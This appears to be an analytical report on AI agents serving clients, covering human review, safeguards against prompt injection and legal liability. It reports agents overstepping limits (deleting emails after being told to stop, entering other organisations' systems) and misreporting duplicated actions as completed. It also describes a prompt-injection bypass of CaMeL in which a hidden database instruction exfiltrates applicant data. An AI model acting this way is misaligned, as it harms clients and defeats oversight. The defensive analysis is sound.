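Three experiments measured both the errors people caught and the correct output they rejected. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) replaced some of an AI's scores for teaching videos with wrong ones, then showed the scores to 12 people with teaching experience.

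| Experiment | Errors caught | Correct output rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 82% of typos, 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, 31% of figures that broke a rule | 79% for one confusing table |
| Yan, with approval of every action | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Dong and colleagues | 44% | 10% |

The workers in the emissions experiment were good at comparing a number with a table but poor at applying a rule, even though the rules were on the same screen. Similarly, a shop's reviewer would probably notice a refund of £400 instead of £40 but could easily miss a misread policy. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. When workers had to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, which suggests that reviewers will disagree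 less often if disagreeing takes more work. Beck and colleagues also tested whether first impressions mattered by making the first three figures all right or all wrong. This did not affect later performance, but three figures are a very short run compared with months of work.

In Yan's experiment, people who had to review every action spent about eight seconds on each. Of this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, and 35% let the assistant read private messages. Another group saw only the actions that a screening model flagged as doubtful. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people blocked only 54% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only 40%, mostly because they chose "ask me" and then approved the action when asked. All three groups reported a high level of control. However, the actions had no real consequences, and some participants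 may have welcomed the $12 travel insurance that Yan counted as an error.

Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors given recommendations with errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%, while those given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

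Reviewers can also reject good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals choose between pairs of applicants. The professionals favoured women when they had no AI, but favoured men when advised by an AI that did so, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They were no more likely to follow a fairer AI than this one, and they overruled both AIs so often that most would have earned more by following the advice. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

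Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, while many of the other nine used online workers with little reason to care. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public, but they were no more likely to accept correct advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their old habits.

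Experiments with online workers may therefore understate how well professionals review cases in their own field. They may also overstate it, because errors are far more common in the experiments than in real work. In the emissions experiment, four of the last seven figures were wrong, whereas a reviewer at work might see one error in 50 decisions.

### Ways to improve review

Reviewers do better when they can check the evidence quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in debt cases, where a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 6%, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt.

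An explanation is less useful to a reviewer when it comes without evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that explanations of an AI's output don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when an output is hard to check.

Warnings can help if they are specific to the case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received recommendations that were wrong in half the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

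*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the right expertise, and excluding anyone who benefits when the output passes. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Without such a test, a deployer that sees few corrections can't tell whether its agent is accurate or its reviewers are missing errors.

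Good review can take more time than the agent saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports researchers' conclusion that doctors may spend longer editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient than writing their own.

### Reviewing everything or only the doubtful cases

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. If employees review every decision and catch 60% of the errors, they correct 120 and miss 80. At one minute per decision, the review takes about 167 hours a day, which is the work of about 21 full-time employees.

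The deployer could instead send them only the 1,000 decisions in which the agent was least confident. If that tenth contains half the errors, and reviewers catch 80% because they have fewer files and know that these are doubtful, they correct 80 errors and leave 120. At the same pace, this takes two employees. In general, if the reviewed cases contain a share *s* of the errors and reviewers catch a share *c* of those, then

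errors left = 200 × (1 − *s* × *c*)

The saving depends on discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones. The table assumes that confidence follows a bell curve for each group, with the same width but a lower centre for wrong decisions.

| Discrimination | Errors in the least confident tenth | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|
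| 0.83 | 50% | 120 |
| 0.72 | 31% | 150 |
| 0.54 | 13% | 180 |
| 0.50 (no better than guessing) | 10% | 184 |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 for discrimination on the Princeton airline tasks, and the agent with the highest success rate across both Princeton benchmarks scored 0.54. Reviewing the tenth of cases in which each agent is least confident would therefore catch a quarter of GPT-5.5's errors and a tenth of the other agent's. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination differs between kinds of work, so a deployer needs to measure it on its own cases.

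The comparison changes if reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If they overturn 1% of the correct decisions they see, full review creates 98 new errors and leaves 178 in total. Reviewing only the doubtful tenth creates nine and leaves 129, so the cheaper design is now also more accurate. If reviewers overturn more than about 1.2% of correct decisions, full review leaves more errors than no review. Participants in Yan's experiment blocked 5.9% of the actions they should have allowed, although people reviewing a highly accurate agent would probably object less often.

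### Before the action, afterwards or on request

Approval before an action is the only one of these designs that can stop an error before it reaches the client, but it slows every case and tires the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core weakness, and that attackers may exploit it with floods of requests or harmless-looking summaries. Software outside the model also has to enforce the pause for approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting her emails and continued when she told it to stop.

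Checking a random sample of decisions afterwards corrects few individual errors but can reveal recurring ones. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, 200 of them wrong, employees who check 200 decisions will see about four of the errors. But suppose an outdated price list causes 50 wrong answers a day, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of recognising each one she sees. The sample then has about a 45% chance of exposing the fault on the first day and a 98% chance within a week. Correcting the list prevents all 50 daily errors from then on. Clients who have already received wrong answers still need a remedy, and some harm may be irreversible.

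When a client requests a review, the reviewer hears from someone who knows her own case and has a strong reason to disagree. A borrower knows that she repaid her car loan last year, even if neither the agent nor the employee does. However, many clients never ask for a review. Patients appealed roughly 12% of private Medicare denials. If clients challenged the same share of the agent's 200 errors and reviewers corrected 80% of those, about 19 errors would be fixed. Clients are unlikely to challenge errors in their own favour or errors they haven't noticed.

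Deployers can combine these designs. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food-aid programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 25, because this review could find errors the AI missed. These figures depend on assumed detection rates, and agencies have not yet confirmed them in practice.

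### Blame and irreversible harm

Critics argue that mandatory review often protects the deployer more than the client. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator with little real control a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In 2022, the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. A deployer that can point to a reviewer's signature also has less reason to fix the agent.

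The EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to solve this with rules. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias. But making reviewers aware of the bias may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output and still scored lower when it was wrong.

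These criticisms are strongest for routine, high-volume decisions and weaker for rare, irreversible actions. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each case, which costs £1, and catches 60% of errors. If 2% of the £40 refunds an agent pays are mistakes, review saves an average of 48p per refund, less than its £1 cost. If the agent sends one in every 1,000 house deposits of £20,000 to the wrong account, and the bank can't recover the money, review saves an average of £12 per transfer. Review can be worthwhile here even if the reviewer misses many errors, but she has to check the account number against a source other than the agent and be able to stop the payment.

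Deployers should limit how many actions they send for approval because reviewers have limited attention. A bank employee who reviews 20 large transfers a day has time to telephone each client, but one who reviews 2,000 requests of every kind in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each. Automatic limits can block some dangerous actions without human review, and the deployer can check only a sample of small, reversible payments.

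## Which technical safeguards limit the harm?

The most dependable safeguards are checks in ordinary code outside the model, because they limit what an agent can do regardless of what the model writes. However, they can't give the agent good judgement, and most of them do little to reduce opacity.

Suppose the online shop's support agent can read customers' accounts, issue refunds and change contact details. At first the shop gives it full access to the customer database and the payment system, and relies on written instructions to limit what it does. The table lists safeguards the shop could then add.

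| Safeguard | Failures it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Error, compromise | Building narrow tools, more cases for staff |
| Identity checks and rules in code | Error, compromise, some opacity | Rigid treatment of unusual cases |
| Caps on amounts and rates | Error, compromise | Genuine customers wait on busy days |
| Delays and reversible actions | Error, compromise | Slower service |
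| Request identifiers | Error | The payment system has to support them |
| Separate handling of untrusted text | Compromise | The agent completes fewer tasks |
| Filters and monitors | Error, compromise | False alarms |
| Complete logs | Opacity | Storage, another set of private data |
| Staged release and tested shutdown | Error, compromise | Slower launch, staff on standby |

### Narrow tools

Under least privilege, the agent gets only the access its task requires. The shop replaces the general access with three tools, which show the logged-in customer's orders, refund an item to the card that paid for it, and request a change of contact details. The harness fills in the customer number from the login, so the model can't supply a different one. An outsider therefore can't make the agent open another customer's account, whatever they persuade it to believe. The same limit would have helped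 in the PocketOS deletion.

Developers have to build and maintain these tools, and staff have to handle the cases they don't cover, such as a woman who received the kettle as a gift and wants the refund on her own card.

Permissions are harder to set for an agent that has one very broad tool. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection, applied a permission system called Progent to agents that type commands into a computer. Progent did not measurably improve security, and it reduced the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The rules may have blocked so much legitimate work because one command can read, send or delete almost anything. The result covers only *INFUSE*'s adaptation of Progent, but it is a reason to give a support agent a refund tool instead of broad access and a long list of prohibitions.

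### Identity checks and refund rules in code

The shop next adds code that checks each refund the model requests before any money is paid. The order must belong to the customer who has logged in, she must have reported the damage within seven days, and the refund must be no more than she paid. Before an email address changes, the code sends a one-time passcode to the old address, which would have stopped the thieves who took over accounts at Meta. The code never reads the customer's story, so a persuasive story has no effect on these checks. When the code blocks a request, it can also record the rule that actually caused the block.

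The evidence for such checks is good but narrow. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that did not break used application code to check each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

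Code can easily detect a known secret or compare a date with a deadline, but it can't easily determine whether the courier or the customer cracked a kettle, and much of a support agent's work involves judgments like that. Code can also contain bugs, so a shop should test each rule before launch by trying to get around it.

### Caps, delays and reversible actions

Suppose fraudsters find that the agent accepts the same photograph of a cracked kettle again and again. Each claim concerns a real order and passes every rule. If they claim 300 refunds of £40 an hour, and nobody notices for ten hours, the shop loses £120,000. If the code stops all refunds above a total of £1,000 an hour, it loses at most £10,000. In general,

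largest loss = hourly cap × hours until someone notices

The formula needs no experimental support, but the cap has side effects. After a bad delivery of kettles, honest customers would use up the hourly allowance and the rest would have to wait. A cap on the total also helps less at a very large company. The account takeovers at Meta averaged at most about 450 a day, probably too few to stand out among genuine password resets.

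A delay is a suitable safeguard for changes to contact details. A shop could wait 48 hours before a new email address takes effect, send a notice with a cancel link to the old address, and refuse to send password resets to the new one until then. A customer who has lost access to her old mailbox would have to wait two days, and the notice doesn't help a customer who never reads it.

Some actions are easier to reverse than others. The shop can restore an old address exactly. To recover a mistaken refund, it has to charge the customer again, which she may dispute. It can't take back an email that revealed her address to a stranger. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state reverses none of these actions, and Wang and colleagues note that agent software often keeps no record of which outside actions have already happened. The shop therefore has to build reversal into its own tools, for example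 by holding refunds for an hour so that staff can cancel them.

### Refunds that go out twice

Like the agent that paid £900 in rent twice, the shop's agent may repeat a refund when the confirmation gets lost. If it doesn't try again, the customer may get nothing. Looking up recent refunds may not show whether a retry is needed. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that an empty result could mean the refund failed, is still on its way, or went through but isn't visible yet.

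*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study from Microsoft, proves that checking alone can't ensure a request is carried out exactly once. An agent that always completes a refund when the original request has failed must at some point send the request again. If the original is only slow, the agent sees the same things up to that point, so it sends the request again there too, and the customer gets two refunds. The agent could wait safely only if it knew the longest possible delay, and few services publish one.

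Conventional programs attach a unique key to each payment, called a request identifier or idempotency key, which prevents a repeated request from causing a second payment. The harness can build this key from the order and the item, without involving the model. Changes of address don't need a key, because setting the same address twice does no harm.

Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 trials with simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work. Each fault occurred at a chosen action, and a ledger recorded what actually happened. The table shows the share of trials with a duplicate for four of the models combined.

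| Fault | Only a few actions accept identifiers | All actions accept them | All accept them, and software attaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action worked, confirmation lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Action worked, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Request took effect late | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

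Better models solve only part of the problem. When a confirmation got lost, the six strongest models produced duplicates in only 0.5% of trials, because they checked whether the request had gone through before retrying. The rate was 56% when the request took effect late and 74% when the network delivered it twice. Agents that had no way to check usually asked a person instead, so they produced fewer duplicates than agents that could check.

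Waiting was a poor substitute for identifiers attached by software when delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours. A rule that assumed a delay of up to an hour got every action done exactly once in 84% of trials, which took an average of 50 simulated minutes each. With the identifiers, this rose to 94% of trials, in a minute and a half.

The identifier must stay the same between attempts. In the trials with late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from retries where the first attempt had no identifier or the agent had invented a new one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the identifier from the agent, the type of action, its content and a time window. A reworded request, or a retry in the next time window, could then get a different identifier. An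 identifier based on the order and item avoids this, but if it doesn't distinguish two kettles in the same order, a customer whose kettles both arrive cracked will get only one refund.

### Recovery from a failed action

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover when an action goes wrong partway. It ran each task once normally and once with a fault, and counted recovery only where the normal run had succeeded. In the main test, on 12 simulated business tasks, the fault was that an action took effect but its confirmation was lost. Two small downloadable models completed 83.5% of normal runs and recovered in 46.7% of the matching runs with a fault.

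Newer models did no better. When software automatically repeated failed calls, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21% of cases and GLM-5.2 in 22%, although both completed more than three quarters of normal runs. These retries duplicated an action in 66% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's trials and 51% of GLM-5.2's.

Recovery depended on when the fault occurred. If it occurred before anything had changed, the same two models recovered in 78% of cases, because a simple retry was safe. On four tasks that involved several linked changes, the only method that ever recovered from a fault partway through was checking before retrying. It succeeded in 26% of cases, with every success on the same task. When Sah and colleagues gave all 12 tasks identifiers that the receiving service enforced, recovery after a lost confirmation rose to 97%, with no duplicates.

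These recovery rates are much worse than the 0.5% duplicate rate that Li found for strong models after a lost confirmation. One likely reason is that *UndoBench*'s software repeated calls automatically, before the model could check what had happened. Li also found that automatic retries reduced the share of trials in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. A shop should therefore switch off automatic retries for refunds unless the payment system accepts identifiers.

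*UndoBench* doesn't test whether an agent can notice and correct a refund for the wrong item. The closest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who studied 95 failed runs and found that no response fully removed the error.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates choosing actions from reading untrusted text, such as a courier's damage report that a customer attaches to a refund request. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models with different powers.

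1. A planning model reads her request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the report. It writes a short program that looks up the order, finds the damaged item in the report and refunds it.
2. A separate model with no tools reads the report and returns a value, such as "kettle".
3. The software that runs the program stores this value out of the planning model's sight, with a tag that records where it came from.
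4. Before each tool call, the software compares the tags with the shop's rules. One rule might forbid any payment to an account number that comes from an attachment.

An instruction hidden in the report to change the customer's email address has no effect, because the program contains no such step. The hidden text could still make the second model return "television" instead of "kettle". *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can alter a value in this way, and that the tags exist to control what happens to that value.

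CaMeL also treats anyone who makes a request as the legitimate user. If an impostor asks in the chat to change an account's email address, CaMeL would plan the change, and only the shop's identity check would stop it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the CaMeL defence eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with task success comparable to an undefended agent's. Later tests found a larger drop in task success. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model must write its whole program before it sees any data, so it has more difficulty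 adapting to surprises.

They also found a way to bypass CaMeL when several agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. All three agents in the system used CaMeL. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted, but pasted the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, and its planning model added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

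In their successor design, multi-CaMeL, agents send each other instructions and data separately, and the receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions. The software rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. The table gives attack success rates on a version of AgentDojo adapted to several agents, with 949 attacks per model and set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
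|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Two older models account for nearly all the successful attacks, so on this test a shop that uses GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks with CaMeL and be no safer. But the benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't show it could resist attackers who adapt. The main argument for using CaMeL despite the lost tasks is that its protection against new steps doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The researchers ran all these tests without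 any rules on the tags, so the results don't show how well CaMeL stops attacks that only change a value.

*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL's design by checking the planned program before it runs. A shop could use such a check to reject any program that would issue a refund without first looking up the order. *INFUSE* tested a simplified CaMeL-style control on agents that type commands and found no measurable security gain. It didn't rebuild the full system, so the result mostly shows that CaMeL's principle doesn't transfer easily to an agent with one very broad tool.

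### Filters, monitors and logs

A filter is a program, often a small model, that scans text for hidden instructions before the agent reads it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that many published filters failed against attackers who adapt. A filter can still catch crude attempts with little computation, but if the shop makes it stricter, it will also block honest customers who write things like "ignore my last message and refund the kettle". Syed and colleagues caution that results for defences that work at different points in a system aren't directly comparable, so the shop can't easily compare a filter's advertised success rate with CaMeL's.

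Monitors track an agent's actions and can alert staff when, for example, the number of email changes doubles within an hour or a refund contradicts the order record. There is often something to find, judging by the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. But a monitor protects clients only if somebody acts on its alerts in time. *When AI agents go rogue* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that Claude models got into other organisations' live systems in three incidents, one of which went undetected for months.

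The shop's logs should record each action using data from the payment system or the database, not the agent's own report. In Li's trials, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of cases where they had duplicated something. A log that kept only the agent's final message would show one successful refund when the bank had paid two.

### Staged release and shutdown

In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly advised organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data before giving them more autonomy, according to TechInformed. The shop could let the agent draft replies for staff in the first month, then pay refunds below £20 for a small share of customers, and handle contact details last.

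Each stage has to be long enough to reveal rare errors. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 0.3%, because an agent with that rate would get through 1,000 cases without one about 5% of the time. At 10,000 cases a month, that rate would produce 30 serious errors. A small shop may need months at each stage to see enough cases, and a new model version would weaken the evidence it has gathered.

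When something goes wrong, the shop needs to stop the agent quickly. An employee should be able to press a switch that makes the payment system reject all the agent's requests, because the model may not obey a message telling it to stop. A rehearsal would show how long this takes, whether refunds already in progress still go out, and who answers the customers whose chats have ended.

### Failures that no single firm can control

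All these safeguards depend on the shop controlling the whole system. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much governance the interacting agents share.

| Situation | Example for the shop | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | A support agent hands a refund to the shop's own payments agent | The shop |
| Several organisations share a set of rules | The support agent asks the courier's agent whether a parcel got damaged | The shop and the courier together |
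| Agents meet on the open internet | A customer's personal agent claims the refund for her | Often nobody alone |

In the courier example, the shop's logs show only the answer the shop received. If the courier pays for damage, it has a reason to set up its agent to deny any damage, and no permission or filter at the shop can correct that. The two firms could agree to keep matching records and let an independent person settle disputes.

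On the open internet, a shop may not know whom an agent represents, and thousands of customers' agents might discover the same wording that gets a refund approved. Refund caps would limit the shop's loss, but honest customers would then have to wait. Reid and colleagues argue that controls for this situation increasingly depend on shared frameworks and public infrastructure, and that standards for identifying agents are among the parts still missing. Their work provides a framework for analysis and doesn't measure how often such failures happen. They found that most customer-facing agents are still tightly scoped, so many of these failures probably haven't happened yet.

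### Official guidance

Singapore's government launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first in the world to offer firms a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. An update on 20 May added case studies and covered multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

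Singapore's agentic AI framework recommends many of the safeguards that the shop has added. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* mentions logs of the agent's planning, least privilege for tools, limits on writing to databases, a list of trusted servers, and isolation for any code the agent runs. Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* adds testing before deployment and human approval before "sensitive actions".

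The American standards agency NIST has made much less progress. It plans to adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to AI, with one set for single agents and another for systems of several agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both as proposals. The only draft outline on the page is for predictive AI, such as scoring models.

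NIST's project mainly addresses compromise, because it aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An agent can misread the refund deadline without breaching any of these. Singapore's recommendations on testing, logging and approval also cover error and opacity.

Neither gives the shop the numbers it needs. "Sensitive actions" could include every £40 refund or only changes of email address. The shop still has to choose its own caps and delays, the error rate at which the agent may move to the next stage, and how fast the shutdown must work. The six agencies' joint advice has the same gap. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, it recommends a gradual approach that starts with "lower-risk tasks", but that phrase doesn't specify when a firm should stop expanding the agent's use.

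For repetitive tasks, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents that may carry less risk, including dropping processes of little value. The shop could have customers change their contact details through an ordinary web form that sends a code to the old address, instead of through its agent. Customers would lose little, and nobody could use persuasion to get around the check.

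## Who is liable when an agent harms a client?

In most cases the client's best claim is against the deployer, which chose to use the agent and can usually pay. The agent can't owe her anything, because it has no legal personality and no money. How much she recovers depends heavily on the kind of loss. The law gives much better protection to a client who paid for something she didn't order than to one who lost money on bad advice.

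### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a passenger who relied on the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

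Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

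He then treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | Finding |
|---|---|
| A duty of care | Air Canada owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| A misleading statement | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own page |
| Carelessness | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Reasonable reliance | Customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another |
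| A resulting loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare |

Rivers awarded C$650.88, which he calculated as the difference between the full and reduced fares. Two addition errors in the decision made this C$20 too low. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The finding of carelessness was generous to Moffatt. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers had little evidence except the wrong answer. Another company might have shown that it tested its chatbot thoroughly. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so Rivers held that it had not proved this defence. The case therefore doesn't establish what happens when a company's terms clearly limit its liability for such answers.

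The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. The tribunal handled claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions do not bind courts or its own members in later cases. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, says the ruling "is not a court decision" but considers it a useful reminder to companies. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Yet PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treated it as the leading example more than two years later.

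Courts elsewhere have agreed in part with the Moffatt decision. Two weeks after it, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held the operator of a business-information website responsible for a false notice that a company was about to lose its registration. The operator blamed an automated process, but the court reasoned that the operator had chosen to use it. In May 2025, by contrast, a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Both cases concerned reputation rather than a customer's purchase, so they don't settle how far another court would follow Moffatt. The Georgia case suggests that warnings and a client's doubts can weaken a claim.

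### Who might pay

Suppose an investor loses £8,000 because her broker's agent sells the wrong shares. The broker rents the agent from a platform vendor, which uses a developer's model.

| Possible payer | Basis for a claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the broker) | Contract, negligence, consumer or financial rules | Terms that limit liability, and proof of what went wrong |
| Platform vendor | Negligence, product liability | The client has no contract with it |
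| Model developer | Negligence, product liability | It may have had no part in how the broker used the model |
| Attacker, if there was one | Fraud or theft | The client can seldom find the attacker |
| Client | None, because she bears whatever nobody else pays | Her own carelessness may increase her share |

The firms may divide the cost among themselves afterwards. A vendor's contract often caps what it owes a deployer, sometimes at one year's fees, so a small broker could owe its clients far more than it can recover from the vendor. These contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, summarised in Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

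A vendor can also be directly liable. In the Workday case, the court let discrimination claims against the company proceed on the theory that it had been the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acted on their behalf.

### Contract, negligence and consumer law

A contract claim is often the simplest because liability for breaking a promise usually doesn't depend on fault. If a shop's policy promises a refund for a cracked kettle and the customer meets its conditions, the shop owes her the £40 she paid, however carefully it set up the agent. An adviser, however, normally promises only reasonable care and skill, so the client has to show that the adviser fell short of that standard.

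An agent can also make a promise that its deployer didn't intend. A buyer generally can't enforce a price he knew was a mistake, a rule that would have worked against the man who got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to offer him a Tahoe for $1. The question is harder when both sides use software. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 case in Singapore, programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The Court of Appeal held that the cancellation broke the contract. To decide whether the trader, B2C2, had exploited a mistake, the court considered what its programmer knew when he wrote the software. That approach suits a program with fixed rules better than an AI agent, because no programmer chose the price that the agent offers.

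A client can sue a firm for negligence without having a contract with it, but courts in common-law countries seldom allow such claims for purely financial loss. Negligent misrepresentation is one of the exceptions, and it requires a statement on which the client relied. Unlike Moffatt, an investor whose agent sells the wrong shares without notice may have no such statement.

Negligence law also treats an AI agent differently from an employee. If a clerk carelessly sends a payment to the wrong person, the employer is usually liable even if it trained and supervised the clerk well. Some scholars want to apply this rule to AI agents. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the research institute LawAI, objects that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so the client would have to show that the deployer itself was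 careless, for example in testing the agent. LawAI would prefer that the law give agents duties of their own.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that they could have foreseen it, and they can still blame another company. The law would have barred Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, but a client must still prove the rest of her case.

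Consumer protection law bans misleading and unfair business practices, often without requiring proof that the business intended to mislead anyone. Clients can sue under it themselves in some places but depend on a regulator in others. It can also void unfair contract terms. In Britain and the EU, a business can't rely on small print that unfairly takes away a consumer's basic rights. American companies, however, can often require customers to use private arbitration instead of suing.

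### The EU's new product liability rules

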